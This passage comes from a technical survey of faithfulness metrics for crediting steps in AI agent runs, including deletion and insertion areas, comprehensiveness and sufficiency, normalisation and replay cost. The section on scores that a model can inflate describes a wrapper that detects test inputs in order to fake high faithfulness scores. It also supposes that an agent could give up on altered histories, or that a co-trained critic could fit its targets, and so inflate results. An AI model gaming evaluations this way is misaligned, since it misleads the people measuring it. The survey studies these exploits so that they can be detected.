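| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Area** | **0.244** | **0.219** | **0.606** | **0.431** |

Y has the better deletion area, and X has the better insertion area. In deletion, both methods remove the login first, and success falls to 0.15. Y then removes the format check, which lowers success by another 0.05, while X removes two searches that are already useless without a login. In insertion, X restores a search right after the login and reaches 0.90. Y restores the format check before a search and is still at 0.15 at that point.

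Random orders have an average area of 0.442 under both curves. Y does much better than random on deletion and slightly worse on insertion, while X does better than random on both.

These probabilities are exact, so noise cannot explain the disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two tests rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Deletion and insertion are rank-non-equivalent because they rank X and Y in opposite orders.

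### How interactions enter the area

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) derives a formula that explains this result. The paper uses the sum $S$ of the curve's heights instead of trapezoids. The trapezoid area is $\left(S - \tfrac{1}{2}[v(\text{none}) + v(\text{all})]\right)/n$. The subtracted term is the same for every order, so both versions rank methods identically.

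The formula needs a way to split $v$ into the contributions of single steps and of combinations. For each set of steps $u$, let

$$\Delta_u = \sum_{w \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|w|}\, v(w).$$

For one step, $\Delta_u$ is the rise in success probability when the experimenter restores that step alone. For two steps, it is their interaction, measured relative to the run with every step replaced. The success probability $v(S)$ is the sum of $\Delta_u$ over all subsets $u$ of $S$, including the empty set.

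Only five of these terms are nonzero in the four-step run. The empty set contributes 0.10, D contributes 0.05, and the pairs AB and AC contribute 0.80 each. The triple ABC contributes −0.80 so that the record is not counted twice when a run includes both searches.

Now let $\lceil u \rceil$ be the position of the last member of $u$ in the insertion order. The term $\Delta_u$ is missing from the curve until that member returns, and is then present at every point up to the end, which makes $n - \lceil u \rceil + 1$ points. Summing over all sets gives

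$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(S_k) = \sum_u \bigl(n - \lceil u \rceil + 1\bigr)\,\Delta_u.$$

For X's insertion order the sum is

$$5(0.10) + 3(0.80) + 2(0.80) - 2(0.80) + 1(0.05) = 2.95,$$

with the terms in the order empty set, AB, AC, ABC, D. This matches the column in the table (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95). For Y it is 2.25. The login and the first search earn their 0.80 only once both are back, which happens at position 2 for X and position 3 for Y.

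On a deletion curve, an interaction disappears as soon as the *first* of its members is removed. Every interaction in this run involves the login, and both methods remove the login first, so all the interactions disappear at that step. After that, only the position of the format check can separate X from Y.

Hama and colleagues show that, without interactions between steps, insertion and deletion give the same score once each is measured from the straight line between its endpoints. The areas under the two curves would then always add up to $v(\text{none}) + v(\text{all})$, which is 1.05 here, but X's areas add up to 0.85 and Y's to 0.65.

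### What a random order scores

An area of 0.431 is hard to interpret without a reference. Hama and colleagues measure the area between the curve and the straight line joining its start and end, because the outputs of the models they study can start and end at any value. Agents have the same problem, since the success rate with every step replaced may be well above zero. In the four-step run, the area under the line is 0.525, so on average X's insertion curve is 0.081 above the line and Y's is 0.094 below the line.

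If there are no interactions, a random order lands on the line on average. With interactions it generally does not. Hama and colleagues show that in a random order the last member of $u$ has an average position of $|u|(n+1)/(|u|+1)$. Substituting this into the formula gives an expected sum of

$$\sum_u \frac{n+1}{|u|+1}\,\Delta_u,$$

which is 2.292 for the four-step run, or an area of 0.442 after conversion. An interaction between two steps has to wait for the later one, so positive interactions pull the insertion curve of a random order below the line. Judged by the line, Y looks clearly bad on insertion, but it is only 0.010 worse than chance.

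Hama and colleagues found the same effect in real data, using a model that predicts particle masses from electron collisions. When they paired data points at random, random orders averaged +3.8 on insertion and −3.8 on deletion, on a scale where the line is 0 and positive is good. The two deviations always cancel on average, so they suggest adding the two corrected scores when insertion and deletion disagree. That sum equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.363 for X and 0.213 for Y. Random orders average exactly 0. The sum favours X because X's lead on insertion is larger than Y's lead on deletion, but it hides that Y did better on deletion.

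A long run has too many possible step orders to average over them all, but estimating the chance curve needs no more replays than an ordinary curve, because the experimenter can draw a new random set of the right size for each of the $K$ replays at each point. *ICE* (2026) makes a similar comparison for reasoning chains by removing or keeping random subsets of the steps, though it calls this evidence preliminary.

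The average does not show how often a random order does well by luck. Of the 24 possible orders of the four steps, 8 score at least as well as X on insertion, including X's own. On deletion, 6 score at least as well as X and 2 at least as well as Y. One short run therefore provides little evidence for a credit method, even if the experimenter knows every probability exactly.

### The Shapley order is not always the best

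Ranking steps by Shapley value does not always give the best area, even though the Shapley value takes account of every combination of steps. Hama and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three variables. The separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, and the first two variables have an interaction $A$ between −2 and −1, so they partly duplicate each other. The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its members, so when $A = -1.5$ the three values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, and the Shapley order is 1, 2, 3.

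In that order, the insertion curve has the heights 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. In the order 1, 3, 2, the heights are 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. The second sum is higher because, once the first variable is in, the second adds only 0.5 while the third still adds 1. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which the second variable comes before the first, but the curve measures only what the second variable adds after the first.

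In the four-step run, ranking the steps by their Shapley values gives X's order, with B and C tied, and an area of 0.606. The order A, B, D, C scores 0.619 because, after one search, the format check adds more than a second search does. A method can therefore match the Shapley values exactly and still get less than the best area.

The Shapley order is best when $v$ is an increasing function of a sum with one term per step, as in logistic regression. An agent's run would satisfy this condition if each missing step multiplied the chance of success by its own fixed factor, but a run where two searches can replace each other does not.

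The limited evidence from agents suggests that the loss is often small. *SkillShapley* (2026) applied removal curves to the steps of three agent skills, each with few enough steps to compute exact Shapley values. Removing steps in Shapley order lowered performance faster than removing them in order of leave-one-out effect or at random. This result partly follows from the method, since the Shapley values were averages over removals of the same steps.

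*Agents that Matter* (2026) ranked whole agents in multi-agent teams and averaged performance over interventions on the top 0, 1, 2 and so on, which gives an area under the curve. Across 47 settings, leave-one-out rankings trailed Shapley rankings by only 0.005 on average, and the median spread between four ranking methods was 0.008. The area varied far more with the kind of intervention, averaging 0.21 for removing agents, 0.27 for replacing their models and 0.49 for optimising their prompts. Some of that difference is expected, because better prompts should raise performance and removing agents should lower it. If methods for crediting steps score as closely as these methods for ranking agents, many of them will be hard to tell apart without a large number of runs.

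### What the curves reward

The areas depend only on the order in which a method ranks the steps. Method X assigns credits of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, but a method that assigned 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 to the same steps would get the same curves. This is a serious limitation if the credit is meant for training, where the size of each step's credit determines how strongly it is reinforced. A method that gives every step equal credit, as GRPO does within a single run, scores the same as a random order because all the steps are tied.

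Steps near the top of the order carry the most weight. In an $n$-step run where steps don't interact, the insertion sum counts the effect of the top-ranked step at $n$ points, the second at $n-1$, and the last at one, so in a 30-step run the top step has 30 times the weight of the bottom step.

Interactions can make the difference much larger. Once the login is deleted from the four-step run, the order of the other three steps can only move the deletion area between 0.219 and 0.244. X and Y are at the two ends of this range, and their entire difference on deletion comes from a format check worth 0.05, measured in a run that has already failed in most cases. If a method removed a search first and the login second, its area would be at least 0.431, so this deletion test mainly checks whether the login comes first.

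Insertion puts more weight on finding a complete working combination early. Restoring steps in the order B, A, D, C scores 0.619, the same as A, B, D, C, although the first order ranks a search (B) above the login (A). The scores match because neither of these two steps helps without the other.

### Signed credit and failed runs

Some methods give negative credit to steps they consider harmful, so an experimenter must choose whether to sort steps by signed value or absolute size. Signed order fits the curves better because they track success, which helpful steps raise and harmful steps lower. Sorting by size can put a very helpful step next to a very harmful one, and removing both may leave success unchanged. Hama and colleagues use signed order for their insertion and deletion tests. They consider absolute size the right choice when measuring a model's error after retraining it without the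 top features, where the direction of an effect does not matter.

With signed credit, a deletion curve may fall and then rise again as the harmful steps are deleted. The area under the curve is still well defined, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean that success dropped and stayed low.

Failed runs cause a bigger problem. If the kept steps lead to failure almost every time, the deletion curve starts near zero and has no room to fall. Unless the order removes a harmful step early, the area stays close to zero. That looks like an excellent score, but a random order may get it too.

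For failed runs, it makes more sense to remove the most blamed step first and look for a rise in success. Suppose a ten-step run always fails because step 4 overwrites a file, but succeeds 90 percent of the time when the experimenter replaces that step. A method that blames step 4 most will reach 90 percent success at the first point on the curve. If the experimenter then goes on removing useful steps, success falls again, so the area under the whole curve depends both on whether the method found the error and on how it ranked the other steps. Stopping once no steps with negative credit remain avoids this, but methods that blame different numbers of steps then produce curves of different lengths. In either case, failed and successful runs need separate averages, because a good area is high for failed runs and low for successful ones.

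### The best and worst achievable areas

Even a perfect ranking gets different areas on different runs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, one with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When the inputs are removed one at a time in the correct order, from largest weight to smallest, the average drop in output is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on a single input.

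Interactions between inputs also change the limits. If either of two inputs is enough, as with the two searches, removing one has no effect, so the best possible drop is low. Edin and colleagues built one model from such pairs and another from pairs where both inputs are necessary. The best possible score was 0.60 for the first model and 0.925 for the second.

They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any order could reach:

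$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

For the four-step run, the areas of all 24 orders lie between 0.219 and 0.619, on both curves. Rescaling them so that 1 is always best gives:

| Order | Deletion area | Normalised | Insertion area | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.244 | 0.94 | 0.606 | 0.97 |
| Y | 0.219 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 0.53 |
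| Random, on average | 0.442 | 0.44 | 0.442 | 0.56 |

Y's deletion order is the best possible one, and X is close to the best on both curves.

Rescaling cannot change which method wins within a single run, but it matters when comparing different agents or averaging over runs with different limits. Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. The rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods within a model, but fell as low as 0.25 for rankings of models. Comparing the faithfulness of step credit across agents therefore requires normalised scores, but comparing credit methods on the same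 runs usually does not.

Finding the limits by checking every order is impossible for a long run, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends a few of the best partial orders one feature at a time. They estimate that this needs $B \cdot N^2$ evaluations for $N$ features and a beam of $B$ orders. A beam of 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but one needed 1,000. For a 30-step agent run, a beam of 5 would require testing about 4,500 sets of steps, or 72,000 replays at 16 per set. The search would also favour sets that succeeded by luck, which would make the estimated limits too wide.

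### Cost and noise

Ordinary curves take much less compute, but still a lot. A run of 30 steps has 31 points, so at 16 replays per point, one curve takes 496 replays for each credit method. Both curves for two methods take nearly 2,000, or fewer if the curves share points. The SWE-bench runs mentioned earlier averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If each replay used as many tokens as the original, one curve for a run of average length would take about 136 million tokens.

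With 16 replays, the estimate at any one point is rough, with a standard error of up to 0.125. The area is more precise because it averages over many points, and for 30 steps its standard error is at most 0.023. Short runs benefit less because they have fewer points to average. In the four-step run, X and Y differ by 0.175 on insertion, with a standard error of about 0.037, so 16 replays per point would be enough to show the difference clearly. On deletion they differ by only 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.041, and it would take around 174 replays per point for that difference to reach two standard errors.

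The obvious way to save money is to skip points. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give a bound on the error from measuring only $m$ of $d$ points, chosen at random. For a curve that stays between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimated area is off by more than $t$ is at most

$$2\exp\left(\frac{-2mt^2}{1-(m-1)/d}\right).$$

The bound is useful for images but much less so for short agent runs. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, measuring 184 of the 50,176 points is enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability. A run with 30 steps needs 27 of its 30 points for the same guarantee. The bound also assumes that each point is measured exactly, but replays add noise to the measurements in an agent experiment.

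Evenly spaced points work better for runs of this length. If success never rises along a deletion curve, measuring only every third point of a 30-step run changes the area by at most 0.05. That requires 11 points and 176 replays instead of 496 replays. This limit isn't guaranteed if some steps are harmful, because deleting them may make the curve rise between measured points.

### Optimising the area directly

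The area used to test a credit method can also be its training objective. Møller and colleagues did this for images with Ra-NEM. They trained a small network to produce a heatmap that keeps the classifier's probability high when only the top $k$ pixels remain, with $k$ drawn at random during training. On 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for the method from *RISE*. Ra-NEM scored best on three classifiers and fifth on the other.

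Møller and colleagues show that if the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets, the order with the largest insertion area also picks the best set of every size. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models, and it does not hold for the four-step run. The best single step to keep in that run is the format check, with a success probability of 0.15, but the best pair is the login and a search, with 0.90. An order that starts with the format check therefore cannot have the best pair as its first two steps.

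They also claim that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when both curves use the same replacement. The text describes removing features from the top of the ranking, but the deletion formula keeps the top-ranked features at every point, so it removes features from the bottom. For removal from the top, the identity is false in general. X's insertion area is 0.606, so the identity would give a deletion area of 0.394, but the actual area is 0.244. The identity would also mean that the two curves always agree about which method is better, and X and Y are a counterexample. The error does not affect the reported scores, because the experiments measured both curves separately, but it undermines the argument that optimising one area automatically optimises the other.

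A method trained to optimize the area will naturally score well on it. Møller and colleagues trained with the same two replacements they used for testing, constant pixels and blur, plus random noise. They also checked other properties, including how much of an image they had to remove before the classifier changed its prediction, but that is another removal test. On ResNet50, they had to remove 17 percent with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24 percent with *RISE*'s. For agents, an experimenter could search for the order of steps with the best area in the same way. To learn whether that order reflects more than the chosen replacement and chance variation in the original replays, they would have to score it on new replays with a different replacement rule.

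## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

A full curve needs replays at every cut-off, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only one cut-off. To measure comprehensiveness, the experimenter replays the run without the $k$ steps that have the most credit. To measure sufficiency, they replay it with only those steps. If the credit is right, the run should fail without its top steps and come close to succeeding with them alone.

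### From passages to steps

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two scores for text classifiers in *ERASER*. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its prediction for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the passage that an explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

For a trajectory, the set $T_k$ of the $k$ top-credited steps takes the place of the passage, and the success probability takes the place of the model's confidence:

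$$C_k = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all} \setminus T_k), \qquad S_k = v(\text{all}) - v(T_k).$$

Both scores measure a drop in success, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The sign of the sufficiency score is easy to get wrong, and some researchers reverse it so that high is good for both. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the run does better without its top-credited steps, which suggests that at least one of them was harmful.

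The scores require few replays. Each cut-off needs three estimates, which is 48 replays at 16 per estimate, however long the run is. At the same 16 per estimate, the two full curves for a 30-step run take 992 replays.

At $k = 1$, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out effect of the top step. *TrajEvolve* (2026) applies this kind of test to every step of successful runs in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table and searched two drawers without success before it found the knife. The task could still be completed without the first move of either search, so *TrajEvolve* labels those moves redundant. Without those moves the agent could not open the drawers, so the opening actions get the same label without further replays. The six steps of finding, taking, cleaning and delivering the knife were all necessary. *TrajEvolve* uses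 these labels directly as credit for training.

### The cut-off decides the verdict

In the four-step run, X ranks the steps A, B, C, D and Y ranks them A, D, B, C. Their scores at each cut-off are:

| $k$ | Comprehensiveness, X | Comprehensiveness, Y | Sufficiency, X | Sufficiency, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
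| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average, $k$ = 0 to 4** | **0.65** | **0.67** | **0.36** | **0.50** |

At $k = 1$ the methods tie, because both pick the login. At $k = 2$ Y is slightly ahead on comprehensiveness but far behind on sufficiency, because runs that keep only X's picks, the login and a search, nearly always succeed, while runs that keep only Y's, the login and the format check, hardly ever do. At $k = 3$ Y wins on both scores, because it picks the login, one search and the format check, which are all the run needs, while X adds a second search. An experimenter who chooses $k$ after seeing the results can therefore report a tie, a split or a clear win for Y.

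DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked. Agent runs rarely come with such annotations. Choosing the $k$ that gives the best scores isn't safe either. Zhao and Aletras (*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, 2023) rescaled both scores so that higher is better, and found that they generally rose as the selected passage grew. On a reading comprehension dataset, selecting 30 percent of the text gave better scores than selecting 20 percent, but the scores were worse at separating real attributions from random ones.

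Scores are usually averaged over several cut-offs. *ERASER* uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. For a 30-step run, rounding up gives the top 1, 2, 3, 6 and 15 steps. All five sets include the top step and none includes the bottom half of the ranking, so the average depends mainly on the first few steps in the ranking. This method fails on very short runs. For the four-step run, four of the five sets would contain only the login.

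*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every cut-off from 0 to $n$. Average comprehensiveness is $v(\text{all})$ minus the mean height of the deletion curve, and average sufficiency is $v(\text{all})$ minus the mean height of the insertion curve. On the same run, these averages always rank methods in the same order as the areas under the curves, so reporting both the averages and the areas is redundant.

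The two scores still disagree after averaging. In the bottom row of the table, Y does better on comprehensiveness and X does better on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues found a similar disagreement in *ERASER* when they compared word scores from a model's gradients with word scores from its attention weights. The gradient scores had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but the attention scores had better sufficiency on five. Those five sufficiency gaps were all below 0.02, so some could be due to chance.

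### Backups and partners

Comprehensiveness measures whether the run can reach its outcome without the chosen steps, and sufficiency measures whether those steps alone are enough to reach it, but each measure misses some cases.

Comprehensiveness misses steps that have a backup. If a method ranks the first search highest, its comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ is zero, because the second search still finds the record. Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one of the three adjectives leaves the review positive. A larger $k$ helps only if the method ranks all the backups in the top $k$. Testing each step by removing it alone would label both searches redundant, and an agent that learned to skip every step with that label would never find the record.

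Sufficiency misses steps that only have an effect together with another step. The login alone scores 0.85, the worst possible value, because a login without a search achieves nothing. The format check alone scores 0.80. At $k = 1$, a method that ranks the format check first therefore gets a better sufficiency score than one that ranks the login first, although the login has by far the largest effect in the run.

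The two small models that Edin and colleagues built from pairs of inputs show the same pattern. The model where either input of a pair is enough has a lower maximum comprehensiveness than the model where both are necessary, but its best achievable sufficiency is a fairly good 0.325, compared with 0.65 for the other model (lower is better). If an agent double-checks everything, even perfect step credit will therefore have low comprehensiveness.

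*CRISP* (2026) gives a language model the full trajectory of a search agent and asks for the smallest set of steps that preserves the evidence for the final answer. The model is instructed to keep partners, including steps that only supplied a link a later step needed, and to drop backups, whose evidence another retained step provides more directly. It also drops searches that merely ruled something out. The model judges sufficiency by reading the transcript, so the labels have all the weaknesses of model judges. Replaying only the selected steps would be a natural way to check them.

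A ranking that is optimal on both scores does not always exist. Zhou and Shah used a beam search on short film reviews to look for the word order with the largest difference between average comprehensiveness and average sufficiency. The search reached 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best of five standard methods, and 0.218 and 0.212 for random orders. They take this as a sign that an explanation can be optimal on both scores at once, but it shows only that the search beat the other methods on both. In the four-step run, no order is optimal on both, because the best comprehensiveness requires the format check in second place and the best sufficiency requires a login and a search in the first two places.

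### Normalised scores

A comprehensiveness of 0.30 means one thing for an agent whose success falls from 0.95 to 0.10 when it loses every step, and another for an agent whose success falls only to 0.60. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured this range and called it the null difference. For a run it is

$$N = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none}).$$

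Their normalised scores, rewritten for steps, are

$$\text{NormComp}_k = \frac{C_k}{N}, \qquad \text{NormSuff}_k = 1 - \frac{S_k}{N},$$

with both clipped to lie between 0 and 1. High is now good for both. In the four-step run $N$ is 0.85, so at $k = 2$ X scores 0.94 on both, while Y scores 1.00 on comprehensiveness and 0.06 on sufficiency.

Carton and colleagues made the change because one of their classifiers, which looked for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. For a harmless comment, an explanation that selected no words therefore scored 0.971 for sufficiency, on a scale where 1 is best. If an agent usually succeeds from a fresh start, any set of steps will likewise look sufficient under a redraw, because the agent fills in the rest.

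Dividing by $N$, like Edin and colleagues' rescaling, matters for averages over runs and comparisons between agents. Within one run, it can only create ties, through clipping. Carton and colleagues tested passages that humans had marked as evidence. On five of six datasets, they found lower raw sufficiency with RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than with logistic regression or random forests. Their rescaling adds little computation because it needs only one extra estimate, the success rate with every step replaced.

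Dividing by $N$ makes the scores unreliable when $N$ is small. If a run succeeds 95 percent of the time and a redraw of every step succeeds 90 percent of the time, $N$ is 0.05. With 16 replays for each estimate, the standard error of $N$ is about 0.09, so the normalised scores are mostly noise. For a failed run, $N$ is usually zero or negative, which makes the scores meaningless.

Carton and colleagues also tried to tell backups from partners by dropping a random part of the chosen passage and watching how fast both normalised scores fell:

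| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | every part matters by itself |
| slowly | fast | parts duplicate each other |
| slowly | slowly | some parts are irrelevant |
| fast | slowly | parts need each other |

The table is less useful when a run contains both steps that duplicate each other and steps that need each other. For X's top three steps, the login and both searches, both normalised scores start at 0.94. Dropping one of the three at random lowers sufficiency to 0.63 on average and leaves comprehensiveness at 0.94. In the table, this pattern means that the steps need each other, which is correct for the login but misses that the two searches are duplicates.

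### Removing steps in proportion to their credit

Like the areas under the curves, the scores so far ignore the size of each step's credit. Zhao and Aletras wanted it to count. In a language model each word is a vector $x_i$, and they randomly erase part of the vector, depending on the word's attribution $a_i$:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and $q_i$ is the probability that each element of the word's vector is kept. Soft sufficiency sets $q_i = a_i$, which leaves important words mostly intact, while soft comprehensiveness sets $q_i = 1 - a_i$, which removes the most from important words. Carton and colleagues' normalised formulas are then applied to the resulting text, and no cut-off is needed.

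To test the change, Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric scores a real attribution higher than a random one. Averaged over five attribution methods and four datasets, it rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Only the 0.529 is above the 0.5 that choosing at random would give. Their formula counts ties as failures, and clipping makes ties more likely, which may explain part of the shortfall.

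An experimenter cannot erase 30 percent of a login. The closest equivalent for an agent is to keep or replace each whole step at random, with its credit as the probability, and to average over many draws. (Negative credit would first need rescaling.) For soft sufficiency in the four-step run, the success probability is then

$$0.10 + 0.80\,q_A\bigl[1-(1-q_B)(1-q_C)\bigr] + 0.05\,q_D$$

with each $q_i$ equal to the step's credit. Measured as a fall from 0.95, soft sufficiency is 0.69 for X and 0.78 for Y, so X is still better. Soft comprehensiveness is 0.42 for X and 0.65 for Y. Y's lead is much larger than the 0.05 at $k = 2$, because Y gives the login a credit of 0.80 and so removes it in 80 percent of the draws, while X removes it in only half.

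This makes the scores depend on the scale of the credit, so they can improve even when the relative credit of the steps stays the same. Suppose X doubled all its numbers, to 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Soft sufficiency would improve from 0.69 to 0.27 and soft comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.81, because the sufficiency test would keep two steps on average instead of one, and the comprehensiveness test would remove two instead of one.

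*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found this bias in practice. On film reviews, with a Llama model and a variant that masks whole words, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. The random attributions also got the better soft sufficiency score, 0.132 against at most 0.089, where high is good. The proposed remedy is to fix the expected share of retained words, $\pi$, and to raise every method's scores to whatever power $\alpha$ achieves it:

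$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

A numerical search finds $\alpha$ separately for each method and input. Repeating the test for $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the final score is the area under it. For comprehensiveness, $\pi$ is the expected share that the test removes.

With this control, random attributions ranked last of nine methods on average sufficiency for both language models. On comprehensiveness, however, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when $\pi$ was above about one half.

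X and Y need no correction at $\pi = 0.25$, since each method's credits sum to 1 over four steps and so already average 0.25. But raising scores to a power does not entirely remove the effect of scale. At $\pi = 0.5$, X's original credits become 0.73, 0.58, 0.43 and 0.26, with a soft sufficiency of 0.39. The doubled credits already average 0.5, so they stay unchanged and score 0.27. Dividing every method's credits by their sum before applying the power would remove this difference.

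### Scores that a model can inflate

Incomplete texts, like incomplete runs, are unfamiliar to a model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that scores computed from such inputs partly reflect chance. They imagine a classifier that rates the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the experimenter replaces the word with a mask token that the classifier has never seen. The classifier's output for that token depends on its random starting weights and similar factors, and every comprehensiveness score for this classifier is calculated from that output.

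Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an ordinary text, an explanation alone, or a text with its explanation removed. A wrapper around the classifier used the detector's output to decide how to handle each input. It passed ordinary texts to the original classifier, but returned a confidence of 1 in the predicted label for an explanation alone and 0 for a text with its explanation removed.

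Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same, but the scores changed. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations of film reviews, and from 0.03 to 0.73 for integrated gradients on a set of yes/no questions. Averaged over four explanation methods, comprehensiveness improved by 0.59 on the reviews and 0.63 on the questions, while sufficiency improved by 0.05 on the reviews and 0.20 on the questions.

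These averages match the individual results, but the scores for random explanations are identical to two decimals on both datasets, which suggests a copying error. Without those scores, sufficiency on the reviews improves by less than 0.01, so the exploit worked on only one of the two metrics there. Sufficiency had little room to improve because the classifier was already confident when given only the explanation. Whichever dataset the random scores belong to, random explanations with the wrapper reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65, higher than any method without the wrapper on either dataset.

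Whether an agent could do the same probably depends on the kind of replay, though this is an inference. When the experimenter cuts a step from the transcript and reads the model's probabilities, a wrapper would work as it does with text. When the experimenter holds all later actions as recorded, the agent makes no decisions after the change, so it cannot react. When the agent is free to continue, it could notice the gap and give up, which would raise comprehensiveness for any step the experimenter removes. Sufficiency would be harder to inflate, because the agent would have to complete the task, and a checker in the environment decides whether it did.

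An agent could produce this pattern without intent, for example if it has learned to stop and report an error when its history looks damaged. A simple control is to remove random sets of $k$ steps. If this lowers success as much as removing the top-credited steps does, the agent is probably reacting to the gap rather than to the loss of particular steps, though a run in which most steps are necessary would give the same result.

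Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. They added a randomly masked copy of every text to the training data, with the same label, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. A developer could similarly train an agent on runs with skipped turns. The scores would then describe the retrained agent, so the remedy makes sense only if the developer intends to use that agent. Retraining also would not stop someone from adding a wrapper afterwards.

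A learned credit model could also go wrong if a developer trains it together with the agent and rewards credit that matches a target. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) studied a similar problem in text classifiers. They added a training penalty whenever the attention in the model's top layer disagreed with the words that humans had marked as important. Agreement between the two rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. But agreement measured with DecompX, an attribution technique that takes all layers into account, barely changed, going from 58.5 to 58.4. Training had changed the attention that the penalty measured, but the model still relied on much the same words.

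By analogy, a critic that shares its weights with the agent could learn to output credit that fits the replay results in its training data, while the agent keeps choosing actions as before. If the replays all used null actions, the critic might also learn only which steps make a run fail when replaced with a null action. New runs with a different replacement rule would reveal this second problem. To find out whether training changed what the agent relies on, the developer would have to replay the agent from before and after training and compare the measured effects of its steps, without using the critic.

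## Removal tests on reinforcement learning agents and reasoning chains

Researchers designed the deletion and insertion areas, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for images and texts, which a model receives all at once. Others have since run similar tests on sequences of decisions. These tests differ in what the experimenter removes (an action, a sentence, a tool) and which outcome they measure (total reward, a correct answer, the next action), so only some provide evidence about step credit.

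### Randomising one window of actions

The closest precedent comes from agents that play games or control simulated robots. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to improve such agents by restarting their training from the most important steps of a run. To rank the steps, they adapted StateMask, a 2023 method. At each step, a second network, called the mask, either lets the agent act normally or makes it take a random action. The mask's training reward is the agent's total reward plus a small bonus for every randomised step. A step's importance is the probability that the mask does not randomise it.

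This amounts to searching for a small sufficient set of steps. With null actions instead of random ones and a bonus below 0.05, the best mask for the four-step run would keep the login, the format check and one search, and replace the other search.

The StateMask fidelity score, which RICE also uses, then tests the ranking by removal:

1. Slide a window of $l$ steps along a run of $L$ steps and choose the position with the highest average importance.
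2. Replay the run up to the window, take random actions inside it, and let the agent continue normally to the end.
3. Measure the average change in reward, $d$, and compare it with the largest possible change, $d_{\max}$.

$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

A higher score is better. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the window has 10, and randomising it lowers the reward by 60 points out of a possible 200. With natural logarithms, the score is $\log 0.3 - \log 0.1 = 1.10$. If the window needed 20 steps to cause the same drop, the score would be 0.41. A score of zero means that a window with a tenth of the steps causes a tenth of the possible drop.

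The first ratio, $d/d_{\max}$, is much the same as normalised comprehensiveness, except that the removed steps must be consecutive. This restriction matters when a run depends on two steps far apart, because no short window contains both.

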